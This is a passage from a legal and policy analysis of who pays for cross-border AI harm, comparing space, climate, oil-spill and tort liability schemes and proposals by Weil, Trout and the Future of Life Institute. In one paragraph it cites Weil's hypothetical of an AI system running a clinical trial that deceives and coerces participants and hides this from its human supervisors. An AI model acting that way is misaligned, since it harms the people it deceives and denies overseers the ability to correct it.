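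To prove the link, Canada could show pieces of the satellite, but D would have to assemble logs held in several countries.

| What D has to show | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in and what the attack did | Network logs, copies of the malware | The hospital in D |
| That the model wrote or ran the commands | Prompts, outputs and actions, with the time of each | The developer in A, or the hosting company in B |
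| Who gave the instructions | Account, payment and connection records | The developer in A, and an internet provider in C |
| That the developer or its government was careless | Test results, misuse alerts, correspondence with regulators | The developer and government in A |

The best evidence would be a match between the hospital's network records and the developer's log. If the network received a command at 2.14 in the morning and the log shows the model issuing the same command at that moment, there is little left to dispute. Without the developer's log, D may know only that the attack looked automated.

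D has to ask for evidence quickly, because AI companies often delete customers' prompts within weeks. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one member ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the asking state prepares a formal request, but neither China nor Russia has joined. If A is not a member, D has to rely on A's goodwill, as Canada relied on the Soviet Union's when it questioned the Soviet ambassador about the reactor.

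A court can partly make up for missing records by accepting circumstantial evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on such evidence because Albania alone controlled the territory where mines had damaged British ships. D could ask a tribunal for the same latitude when only A's developer can produce the logs. But the Court also required the circumstantial evidence to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

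Liability might also make evidence scarcer. Anthropic investigated the 2025 thefts in its own systems and published the results voluntarily. If such a report could cost the developer's home government millions of dollars, the government might discourage publication, and the developer's lawyers might advise keeping fewer logs. A treaty would therefore need to create a separate duty to keep and share logs.

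**Open weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the developer in A had published the weights, the criminal could have run the model on a computer in C. The hosting company would not be involved and would have no logs, so the only record of the prompts would be on the criminal's own computer. The criminal could also have retrained the model to remove its safeguards, and D might never find out which model it was.

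Under space law, a launching state remains liable for a satellite even if the owner sells it to a foreign company in orbit. The same rule would be harsh on A. If publishing the weights counted as a launch, A would be liable for as long as anyone used them, including for versions that strangers had altered. A would reply that the criminal could have done the same damage with several other free models. This argument would get stronger as more developers published capable models, so each government could avoid paying by pointing to the others. Drafters could instead base liability on the model actually used, whatever the alternatives, but D would still have to identify that model.

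The table uses invented figures to compare how two kinds of claim treat financial loss. The first is a claim under a no-fault treaty with the Space Liability Convention's definition of damage. The second is a claim that a state broke international law, which allows compensation for any damage that can be valued in money.

| Loss to State D | $ million | No-fault treaty with the space definition | Claim for a broken duty |
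|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries from delayed treatment | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruined scanners and pumps | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Erased records and rebuilding the network | 12 | Doubtful | Yes |
| Income from cancelled operations | 24 | Probably not | Yes, if the link is direct enough |
| Publication of patients' records | 10 | Probably not | Possibly, but hard to value |
| Total | 55 | 9 to 21 | Up to 55 |

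Under the treaty, D recovers 16 to 38 per cent of its loss, depending on whether erased data counts as damaged property. Lawyers disagree about similar questions elsewhere. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the experts who restated the law of cyber warfare could not agree on whether a system that stops working, without physical damage, has suffered an "attack". The European Union's new product liability rules treat the destruction of data as damage, but not if the data is used for professional purposes, so they would not cover the hospital's records.

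Schwartz and Berlin's view that property is damaged when it becomes less useful would help D here, since a hospital computer is less useful without its records. An AI treaty could settle the matter by adopting this definition. If it covers neither loss of usefulness nor lost income, it will exclude much of the damage that attacks on computers do. Most of the NotPetya losses came from interrupted business and rebuilding computer systems, not from injuries or broken machines.

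### What states did about Grok

Governments have already had to respond to a large AI harm that crossed borders. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

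Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 12 January. The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), compiled by Reuters, lists other official responses from the start of January to early February. India gave X 72 hours to report on its response to the deepfakes, and Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop them. The European Commission, Britain's media and privacy regulators and Australia's online safety regulator opened investigations. Canada widened an existing one, and French police raided X's Paris office.

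These measures were all aimed at the companies, not at getting compensation from the United States, and no government appears to have demanded it since.

The measures had quick effects. On 14 January, xAI said it had restricted image editing and blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where this is illegal. Malaysia restored access that month after X added safeguards, and the Philippines agreed to do so after xAI promised to remove the tools. A claim between governments would probably not have reached its first meeting in that time. But the blocks did not compensate any of the people in the pictures.

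Slower measures have achieved less. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026 that the European Commission's investigation, which began in January, was still a test of whether Europe could enforce its rules. She added that American officials were pressing European regulators to relax those rules. The United States was not acting as if it expected to pay for what an American company had done, and a European state that asked it for compensation would have added to an existing dispute.

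Missing evidence is unlikely to explain the lack of claims. Grok is xAI's product, and users posted its pictures publicly on X. Regulators could demand documents that a foreign ministry could not. European law requires X to publish an annual assessment of the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk.

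The type of harm probably mattered more. Most of the harm was to people's privacy, dignity and peace of mind, which existing state liability treaties cover poorly or not at all. Governments also disagreed about what was illegal. Australia's regulator said that the images of children it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child abuse material. So the Grok case is weak evidence about what a government would do if an AI system caused deaths in a hospital. It suggests that governments prefer to act against a foreign developer under their own laws when they can, and most can when the developer has customers in their country. When a criminal in State C causes the harm, State D does not have this option unless the same developer also sells its services in D.

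*The Grok Nudify Controversy*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the episode shows the need for international regulation of AI. Vergnolle is more doubtful about new rules, and asks whether Europe should have enforced its existing rules before banning AI tools that undress people. The ban took effect in December 2026.

### Duties that states already have

D might not need a new treaty if international law already obliged A to regulate its AI developers. The best recent support for such a duty comes from an advisory opinion on climate change. In March 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Its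 advisory opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments usually treat them as authoritative on the law.

The Court started from the no-harm rule and the Trail Smelter award, and explained in more detail than before what due care requires. A government must have laws that control private companies as well as its own agencies, and must monitor compliance and enforce them. It must seek out scientific information about the risk, follow current international standards, assess dangerous projects in advance, and sometimes warn and consult other states. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care a state owes, and rich states with strong institutions owe more than poor ones. A state fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is uncertain.

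The Court said that a state commits a wrongful act when it fails to regulate private companies' emissions, in reply to governments that had argued a state does not answer for those emissions. This would help D, which would have to show only that A had neglected to supervise the developer, not that the developer was acting for A's government. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's golden thread. She also points out that customary duties bind states that stay out of the treaties. The United States, for example, still owes these duties, although its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

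Some governments had argued that climate damage could not be traced to a particular state, and others that the Court should presume causation. The Court rejected both arguments. A state can be in breach without causing any damage, but to obtain compensation a claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. Other causes do not excuse a state from paying. An injured state can pursue each responsible state separately, and a tribunal can divide the responsibility among them. In exceptional cases, a court may award a single overall sum when the amount of the damage is uncertain, as the Court did for Congo.

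In the hospital example, D could therefore claim against A for failing to regulate the developer, and separately against C for failing to stop the criminal. Neither state could avoid liability by blaming the other or the hospital's poor security, though a tribunal might reduce the compensation.

### Why the existing duties may not be enough

D would still have more to prove under existing law than under a no-fault treaty. Suppose, using invented figures, that D has a 90 per cent chance of showing that the attack came through the developer's service and, if it succeeds, a 70 per cent chance of showing that the model did the important part of the work. That would be enough under a no-fault treaty, so D's chance of success would be 63 per cent. Under the no-harm rule, D must also show that A failed to impose a safeguard that a careful government would have required (50 per cent, say) and that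 the safeguard would have stopped this attack (60 per cent). Its chance falls to about 19 per cent. Most of the evidence for these two additional steps is in A.

A would also argue that the climate opinion does not apply, because the Court was discussing harm to the environment and an erased hospital database is not part of the environment. D could answer with the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which the opinion quotes. It obliges every state "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate other states' rights. That duty is not limited to environmental harm, but it depends on what A knew, and A's government may have known nothing about one criminal in another country.

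The Court also had stronger scientific evidence on climate change than exists for AI risk. It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body whose reports governments approve, and on figures for each state's share of emissions. No body has comparable authority on AI risk, although the International AI Safety Report has reviewed the evidence since January 2025. AI risk also has no measure like tonnes of emissions for calculating each country's share.

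This matters less for ordinary cyberattacks, because developers have already documented criminals using their models. It matters a great deal for the risk of human extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce that risk, based on the precautionary principle and the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Under the right to life, governments must protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies and natural disasters. In the paper's view, a threat need not be certain or imminent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also accepted that a state can be responsible for harm abroad that begins on its territory.

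Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because courts and committees already hear complaints under it. That is an advantage over the no-harm rule, but it would not help the patients in D much if A were the United States or China. The United States has not joined the regional human rights treaty for the Americas or accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. China has signed but not ratified the treaty that the committee oversees.

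European law is less helpful than the Inter-American Court's approach. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a complaint by six young people from Portugal about the greenhouse gas emissions of 32 other countries, because the six were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The court would probably refuse a complaint from patients in D about weak AI regulation in A for the same reason.

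One case that Druzin and colleagues cite also supports their argument less than it seems to. In a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders, the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. It found in 2022 that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but it rejected the complaint about the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. A government could make the same argument about a danger from AI that has not yet arrived.

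Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, because developers hold the information. That reasoning would help D, which does not hold the logs. But Druzin and colleagues accept that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds in Argentina and Uruguay's dispute over pulp mills.

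Economists and lawyers who oppose such regulation object for a different reason. Druzin and colleagues report the law professor John McGinnis's argument that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while the risk of extinction is speculative, so regulating against it now would do more harm than good. They reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Neither argument settles how much regulation is enough. A government that required some testing could claim to have met its duty, and without an agreed standard, a court would find it hard to say that the tests should have been stricter.

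The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice to clarify what states owe each other over AI, as it did for the climate. A request needs only a vote of the Assembly, so neither the United States nor China could veto it. The court might find that states' duty to regulate private companies covers AI developers, and explain what a careful government must require of them. Its opinion would be advisory, though, and would not give D the developer's logs or require anyone to pay for the hospital.

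## Whether the cost would reach an AI developer

A state liability treaty makes a government liable for an accident. If the government pays out of taxes, the treaty gives the company that caused the accident no added reason to be careful. The Space Liability Convention exposes countries to claims over private rockets and satellites, so those with space industries have had to decide how much of the cost to pass on to the companies. Most make the company liable for only a small part of a very large claim.

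### What a rocket company owes its government

Recourse is a state's right to recover from a company the compensation the state has paid abroad because of that company. Governments usually combine it with compulsory insurance, so that there is some money to recover, and they often cap how much the company owes.

The United States uses insurance first and public money second, under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* and the section before it. To get a launch licence, a company must insure itself for the "maximum probable loss" to outsiders, or show that it could pay that amount itself. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates this loss for each licence, and its regulations include any loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The U.S. Code never requires more than $500 million of cover for such claims,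 and requires less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. The policy must protect the government as well as the company. If Mexico won compensation from the United States over a SpaceX launch, SpaceX's insurer would pay first.

The government has promised to pay the next layer, under what is called an indemnity. The ceiling was $1.5 billion in 1989 and rises with inflation. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, put it at about $2.7 billion, and SpaceNews' *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market* put it at about $3.1 billion in February 2026. The company must pay anything above that. Congress must approve the money before anyone is paid, and the government is not allowed to pay for wilful misconduct. The indemnity dates from 1988 and has always had an expiry date, but Congress has extended it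 nine times since 1999. SpaceNews reported that the latest extension runs to September 2028.

Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 requires a company to reimburse the government for claims arising from its launch, and the Department for Transport's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) cite the Space Liability Convention as one possible source of such claims. At first the regulator could choose whether to limit what the company owed. Since 18 February 2026 it must write a limit into every licence, though the limit need not protect a company guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

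The regulator had already capped the operator's liability in all three launch licences it had issued, according to European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight*. The cap was $250 million for Virgin Orbit in 2022 and £10.5 million each for Skyrora and Rocket Factory Augsburg in 2025. SpaceNews gives the current cap as €60 million, about the same as France's ceiling for its launch company, Arianespace. The British state remains liable to other countries without limit.

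Estonia may do the opposite. On 26 November 2026 its cabinet backed a bill that could make a satellite operator repay everything the state had paid abroad for the operator's accident, even if the operator was not at fault (Teige 2026, *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*). Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident, and could owe the balance after the policy had paid out. The bill would be Estonia's first space law and would also introduce licensing and registration (Faleti 2026, *Estonia Approves Draft of First National Space Activities Act*).

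The table applies each scheme to a hypothetical accident for which the government owes another state $2 billion. It assumes that the company was not grossly negligent and that the American company had to buy the maximum insurance.

| Scheme | Company and its insurer pay | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Britain, €60 million cap | About $71 million | About $1.93 billion |
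| Britain, £10.5 million cap | About $14 million | About $1.99 billion |
| Estonia's bill | Up to $2 billion, about $71 million of it insured | Whatever the company cannot |

Only the Estonian bill would make the company liable for the whole sum. Even then, recovery would be limited to what the company could pay, and few satellite start-ups have $1.9 billion.

### Why governments cap the bill

A liability cap costs a government nothing in a year without an accident. The jobs and investment come immediately, while an accident may never happen, and if one does, a later government will have to pay. Rocket companies can also choose which country to operate in. Their investors dislike unlimited liability, so a country that insists on it has to offer something else in return.

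British ministers justified limiting liability for launches by saying companies had told them that unlimited liability could be a barrier to launching from the United Kingdom. The Department for Transport noted that other launching nations limit liability or provide a state guarantee. Joanne Wheeler, a space lawyer quoted by SpaceNews, said the old rule put the country "at a significant competitive disadvantage". Once several countries have caps, the others can cite them as a reason to adopt their own.

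American companies made a similar case in 2004, when a spokesman for the Aerospace Industries Association told *Satellite News* that the commercial launch industry "would probably wither" without some form of risk-sharing (*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*, 2004). He also said that no commercial American launch had ever ended in catastrophe, so the industry had never needed to draw on the indemnification it described as essential.

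It is unclear how much caps matter to the launch industry. GAO found it unclear whether losing the indemnity would lead customers to choose a foreign launch company over an American one. In Britain, the rocket company Orbex collapsed because it could not raise money, in the same month that the mandatory cap took effect. But a minister who hears that other countries have caps and that companies are nervous will probably not wait for better evidence.

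AI developers would have even more bargaining power with governments than rocket companies do. A rocket company needs a coast or an empty range, while a developer can train a model wherever there are chips and electricity. Governments also see AI as a strategic industry that is worth far more to them than rocket launches. If a treaty made states liable for AI accidents and let each one decide what its developers owed, states would most likely set low caps and have taxpayers cover the rest.

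### Licences that work without a claim

A cap limits what a company pays after an accident, but governments that face treaty claims also regulate companies beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, an American launch licence involves a payload review, an environmental review, and proof that the company can cover the maximum probable loss. The company bears the cost of meeting these requirements before every licensed launch, whether or not the launch causes damage abroad.

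The regulator's power to stop launches is probably a larger incentive than any claim. In April 2023 the first full Starship flight wrecked its launch pad and threw concrete over the surrounding area. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the rocket and required 63 corrective actions, including a stronger pad and redesigned hardware to prevent leaks and fires. Starship did not fly again for seven months, even though no foreign government had made a claim.

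The treaty is partly responsible for such controls, but it's hard to say to what extent. *Implementation of the French Space Operations Act for Launchers* (Cahuzac and Louvel, 2012) describes a law meant to protect people from launch hazards, comply with France's treaties and keep French operators competitive. Even without a liability treaty, the United States would surely license rockets to protect its own residents, since Texans live closer to the launch pad than Mexicans do.

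Insurance can have a similar effect if the premium depends on the risk. If an insurer charges 1 per cent of the sum insured, cover of $500 million costs $5 million a launch, whether or not there is a claim. A safer design that halved the premium would save the company $2.5 million a launch. If the insurer charges everyone the same, a safer design doesn't reduce the company's premium. Britain tries to reflect risk in its rules for satellites, where the required insurance and the cap both depend on the licensed activity, according to *Operating an orbital object in the UK*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

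An AI licence could work in the same way, but the regulator would struggle to calculate a maximum probable loss. Engineers can estimate where the pieces of a rocket will fall, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating the worst harm that a model with a million users might cause at a one-in-ten-million probability.

### The deterrence arithmetic

Without a licence or an insurance requirement, a treaty can influence a developer only through the bill it expects to receive. That is the product of five numbers:

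chance of harm × size of harm × chance that a state claims × fraction recovered × share passed on

Suppose a developer's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage abroad, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the injured state claims, that it recovers a fifth of its loss (about the share of its costs that Canada recovered for Cosmos 954), and that the developer's government passes on half of what it pays. The developer's expected cost is then $1 million a year, or 1 per cent of the expected harm.

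| Change one number and keep the rest | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $1 million |
| Chance of harm rises from 1% to 2% | $2 million |
| Harm rises from $10 billion to $20 billion | $2 million |
| Injured states always claim | $10 million |
| Claimants recover their whole loss | $5 million |
| Government passes on the whole bill | $2 million |
| The last three changes together | $100 million |

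The three fractions are multiplied together, so raising the smallest, which in this example is the chance of a claim, could increase the developer's cost the most. Raising recourse, a major focus of national space laws, from half to complete would only double that cost.

Whether the developer takes a precaution depends on how much money it would save by doing so. Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of the accident. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, well above its cost, but save the developer only $500,000. The developer would need to bear at least 40 per cent of the harm before the programme paid for itself, and no single change in the table raises its share above 10 per cent. It would bear half if claims were certain and claimants recovered in full, but only a fifth if claims were certain and recourse was full, because claimants would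 still recover only a fifth of their losses.

A cap changes the calculation more than any of this. In the example, the government pays $2 billion after a successful claim. With a cap of $71 million, the developer's share is about 3.6 per cent instead of half, and its expected cost falls to $71,000 a year. That cost would not change if claimants recovered their full losses, and it would rise only to $710,000 if a successful claim were certain. A precaution that halved the size of the disaster would save the developer nothing, because the bill would still be far above the cap.

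The three fractions also affect one another. A government that expects to recover more is more likely to claim, so if full recovery raised the chance of a claim from 10 to 50 per cent, the developer's expected cost would rise from $1 million to $25 million. Delay reduces the cost, because a payment made ten years after the accident is worth about 39 per cent of its face value to a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year.

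An accident would cost the developer more than the $1 million. The developer could also lose customers, face lawsuits at home and be shut out of foreign markets, as Grok was for a time. Those costs exist without a treaty, so a drafter has to ask how much the treaty adds to them.

### Harm larger than the company

Even if states always claimed and won, a company can't pay more than it has. A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the harm it could cause. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care and does too much risky activity.

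If a developer worth $5 billion runs a system with a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It will weigh precautions as if the disaster were a tenth of its real size. It also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

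The problem is common in young industries. Virgin Orbit's only launch from Britain failed in January 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy that April. The rocket hurt nobody, but if it had, the British government would have been pursuing a bankrupt company for anything the insurance didn't cover.

Insurance covers harm only up to a limit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, said in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that existing policies tend to top out at about $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use when weighing safety rules, that would cover about a thousand deaths. A million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, roughly twice Germany's annual output.

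Governments can't pay sums like that either. Iraq took until 2022 to finish paying about $52 billion in compensation for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait. That may be the closest precedent for a national-scale payout, and $10 trillion is about 190 times as much. For an AI disaster of this size, a treaty's promise of compensation would mean very little, and so would any incentive that depended on someone having to pay.

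### Evidence from waste, fuel tanks and oil wells

There seems to be no study of whether a state liability treaty has changed what companies spend on safety, and the one formal claim under the space treaty would give a researcher little to work with. Economists have studied liability within the United States, where courts can make a company pay. They have found fairly consistently that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm, and that some try to avoid paying.

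The cleanest evidence concerns hazardous waste. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company does not have to clean up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. The ruling weakened liability in regions where courts had been tougher on parents and changed little elsewhere. Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the two groups of regions in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) and found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The plants do not seem to have produced more, so the more likely cause is that they invested less in pollution control.

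Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaking underground fuel tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). In the 1990s, Michigan closed a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance, and insurers charged more for risky tanks, such as old ones. Using fourteen years of records, the economists compared Michigan's tanks with tanks that a public fund still covered and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. That meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years, and savings of more than $400 million. A government that pays treaty claims for its developers without charging them resembles the public fund.

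Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) looked at oil and gas producers in Texas, many of them tiny firms that could go bankrupt and leave their wells for the state to plug. Texas began requiring every producer to post a bond, which the state could use if the firm broke the rules and disappeared. About 6 per cent of producers left the market almost immediately, and they tended to be small firms with poor environmental records. The smallest four-fifths of those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4 per cent. Groundwater pollution and similar problems fell sharply.

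Liability without a bond can lead large companies to leave dangerous work to small ones that have little to lose. Between 1967 and 1980, American courts were making it easier to sue over slow-acting dangers such as cancer from workplace chemicals. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimates that attempts to avoid this liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent over that period. An AI developer could likewise release its riskiest models through a thinly funded subsidiary.

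These findings support the last step in the arithmetic, that a company changes its behaviour when it has to pay, but they don't show whether a foreign government would demand payment. The effects also ranged from about 5 to 20 per cent where liability was fairly certain, so a developer that bore 1 per cent of the risk would probably change little. Insurers can learn which tanks are dangerous because leaks are frequent, whereas a large AI disaster might happen once or not at all.

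### Competing proposals for developer liability

Lawyers who want AI developers to bear the cost of harm disagree about how to achieve this, mainly for disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make developers strictly liable and charge them for disasters that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that releasing the system had created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay for the risk while it still has money, instead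 of after a catastrophe, when nobody could collect.

Weil's figure covers the whole risk only if such a near miss is certain to happen and reach a court. If that happened for only one risky system in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and a court would have to multiply the damages by ten to cover the full risk. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if disasters happen without smaller failures first.

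Two rules of American law are also obstacles. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of more than nine times the actual harm will seldom be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. He thinks state courts or legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. He answers the objection that no jury could estimate a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe by pointing out that a regulator has to make the same kind of estimate before a failure has provided evidence about the system.

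Near-miss damages would be hard to recover in a claim between governments. The International Court of Justice has held that compensation should not punish. Unless a treaty provided otherwise, a state that suffered $10 million of harm in a near miss could therefore expect at most $10 million, not the $2 billion.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes modeling AI liability on the nuclear industry's. Only developers would be liable for accidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would have to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout argues that because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, would make it pay more than unlimited liability would. He also thinks the developers who get furthest are likely to be those who most underestimate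 the danger, and insurance premiums would charge them for it whatever they believe.

Trout expects the insurers to do part of a regulator's job. They would have too few accidents to set prices from statistics, so they would need to send engineers and study how failures happen, as nuclear insurers do. American nuclear operators also inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It once forced out a utility's chief executive by sending the company's board and the government regulator the warnings he had not acted on. But nuclear operators are also under strict public regulation, so we can't tell from their record what insurance would achieve by itself.

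Weil and Trout both want AI developers to be insured. Weil would require more insurance as models become more dangerous, and would bar a developer from releasing a system that it could neither insure nor back with its own capital. They disagree about capping liability. Trout doubts that liability much beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful. Weil responds to proposals of this kind by arguing that a cap is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

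Who is right depends partly on the developer. For a start-up worth $5 billion, an insured cap of $50 billion greatly increases what it stands to lose. For Alphabet, worth trillions, the same cap greatly reduces it. Trout expects the government to step in above the cap, as under the American launch law. Britain is considering a version of this for satellites. The *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2026) raises the idea of a "Space Re", similar to the country's schemes for flood and terrorism insurance, without committing to it.

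The newest proposal comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. On 24 July 2026 it published a model bill for American states. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis 2026) supports the bill by arguing that no victim or insurer could absorb the largest failures. The bill, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis), imposes strict liability when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

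The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Victims could claim the full damages from any such developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would exempt cloud companies, businesses that use the model and ordinary users, though they could still be liable under other laws. A developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers, or argue in its defence that the system had acted on its own. If it published the model's weights, it would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model.

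The bill does not cap liability, but it also does not require insurance, so a developer with few assets would still be judgment-proof. It makes parent companies liable only if they have day-to-day authority over how the models are built and released. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Bestfoods*, and emissions went up after that decision.

People outside the United States could apparently also sue, because the bill applies to any model its developer has made available in the state that adopts the bill. They would have to show deaths, injuries or property damage on the required scale, since the infrastructure test covers only American systems. A foreign blackout that killed 50 people and caused $10 billion in lost business would not qualify.

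Critics of strict liability consider it premature or unfair. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest essay, argues that norms for careful AI development are still forming, that judges without technical knowledge would shape the industry by accident, and that fifty different state laws would favour the large laboratories that can afford the lawyers. Others object that strict liability makes developers pay however careful they were, even though nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. They add that courts have reserved the strictest rules for activities widely recognised as dangerous, such as blasting, while experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.

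Some of these critics would keep fault liability but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer would have to show it had been careful. That would solve one problem with cross-border claims, which is that the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's own files. Weil objects that under fault liability a company need only follow established practice, which does not yet make the most capable systems safe. Strict liability rewards a developer for discovering new precautions. The critics answer that a sufficiently demanding duty of care would do the same, but that would require courts to recognise a missing precaution before the industry has invented it.

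All these schemes would let victims sue the developer directly, so no foreign ministry would have to decide whether to claim and no government would have to pass the cost on to the developer. Suppose, in the example above, that half the losses lead to lawsuits, claimants still recover a fifth of those losses, and the developer pays all of it. Its expected cost would rise from $1 million to $10 million a year, which is still only a tenth of the harm. Even that depends on foreign victims being able to sue and collect.

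## Claims by victims against companies: oil, nuclear power and hazardous waste

Victims of a foreign tanker spill can usually sue and collect, because governments arranged it by treaty more than fifty years ago. In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which fouled beaches in Britain and France. The owner was a Bermuda company that owned little besides its ships. British lawyers could serve their lawsuit only when a sister ship called at Singapore that July, and French lawyers caught the same ship in Rotterdam the next year. The owner and its insurers settled in 1969 for £3 million, which the two governments shared.

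In the same year, governments adopted a convention that made tanker owners liable for spills, and in 1971 they added a second that set up a fund. Revised versions from 1992 now apply in most coastal countries. By March 2025, 145 states had joined the first and 122 the second, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2025) of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the intergovernmental body that pays claims under the second convention.

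### How an oil spill claim gets paid

If a foreign tanker breaks up and its oil ruins a fisherman's nets, he can claim against the ship's registered owner without showing that anyone was careless. The owner avoids liability only by proving that the damage resulted from war or a grave natural disaster, or that it was caused entirely by a third party's sabotage or by a public authority's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids.

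When a treaty directs all claims to one party, lawyers call this channelling. The convention bars claims against the crew, pilot, charterer, manager, operator and anyone salvaging the ship. The fisherman need not work out which of several companies in several countries made the mistake, and only the owner has to insure against the claims. The owner can still try to recover the money from the others afterwards.

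The victim of a tanker spill sues in the country where the damage happened, and no other country's courts may hear the case. The tanker's flag and the owner's nationality make no difference. Other member states must enforce the judgment. Because every member accepted these rules on joining, no government has to consent to a particular case. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet Union could have blocked any lawsuit against it by refusing to consent.

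In return, the owner's liability is capped according to the size of the ship. At 2025 exchange rates, the cap is about $6 million for a tanker of up to 5,000 units of gross tonnage, plus $838 for each additional unit, up to a maximum of $119.3 million. An owner loses the cap only by causing the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the cap on the owner's liability and carry a certificate of that insurance. Ships registered in non-member states also need the certificate to use a member's port. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which can still pay if the owner's only ship has sunk. This solves much of the judgment-proof problem, but only up to the cap.

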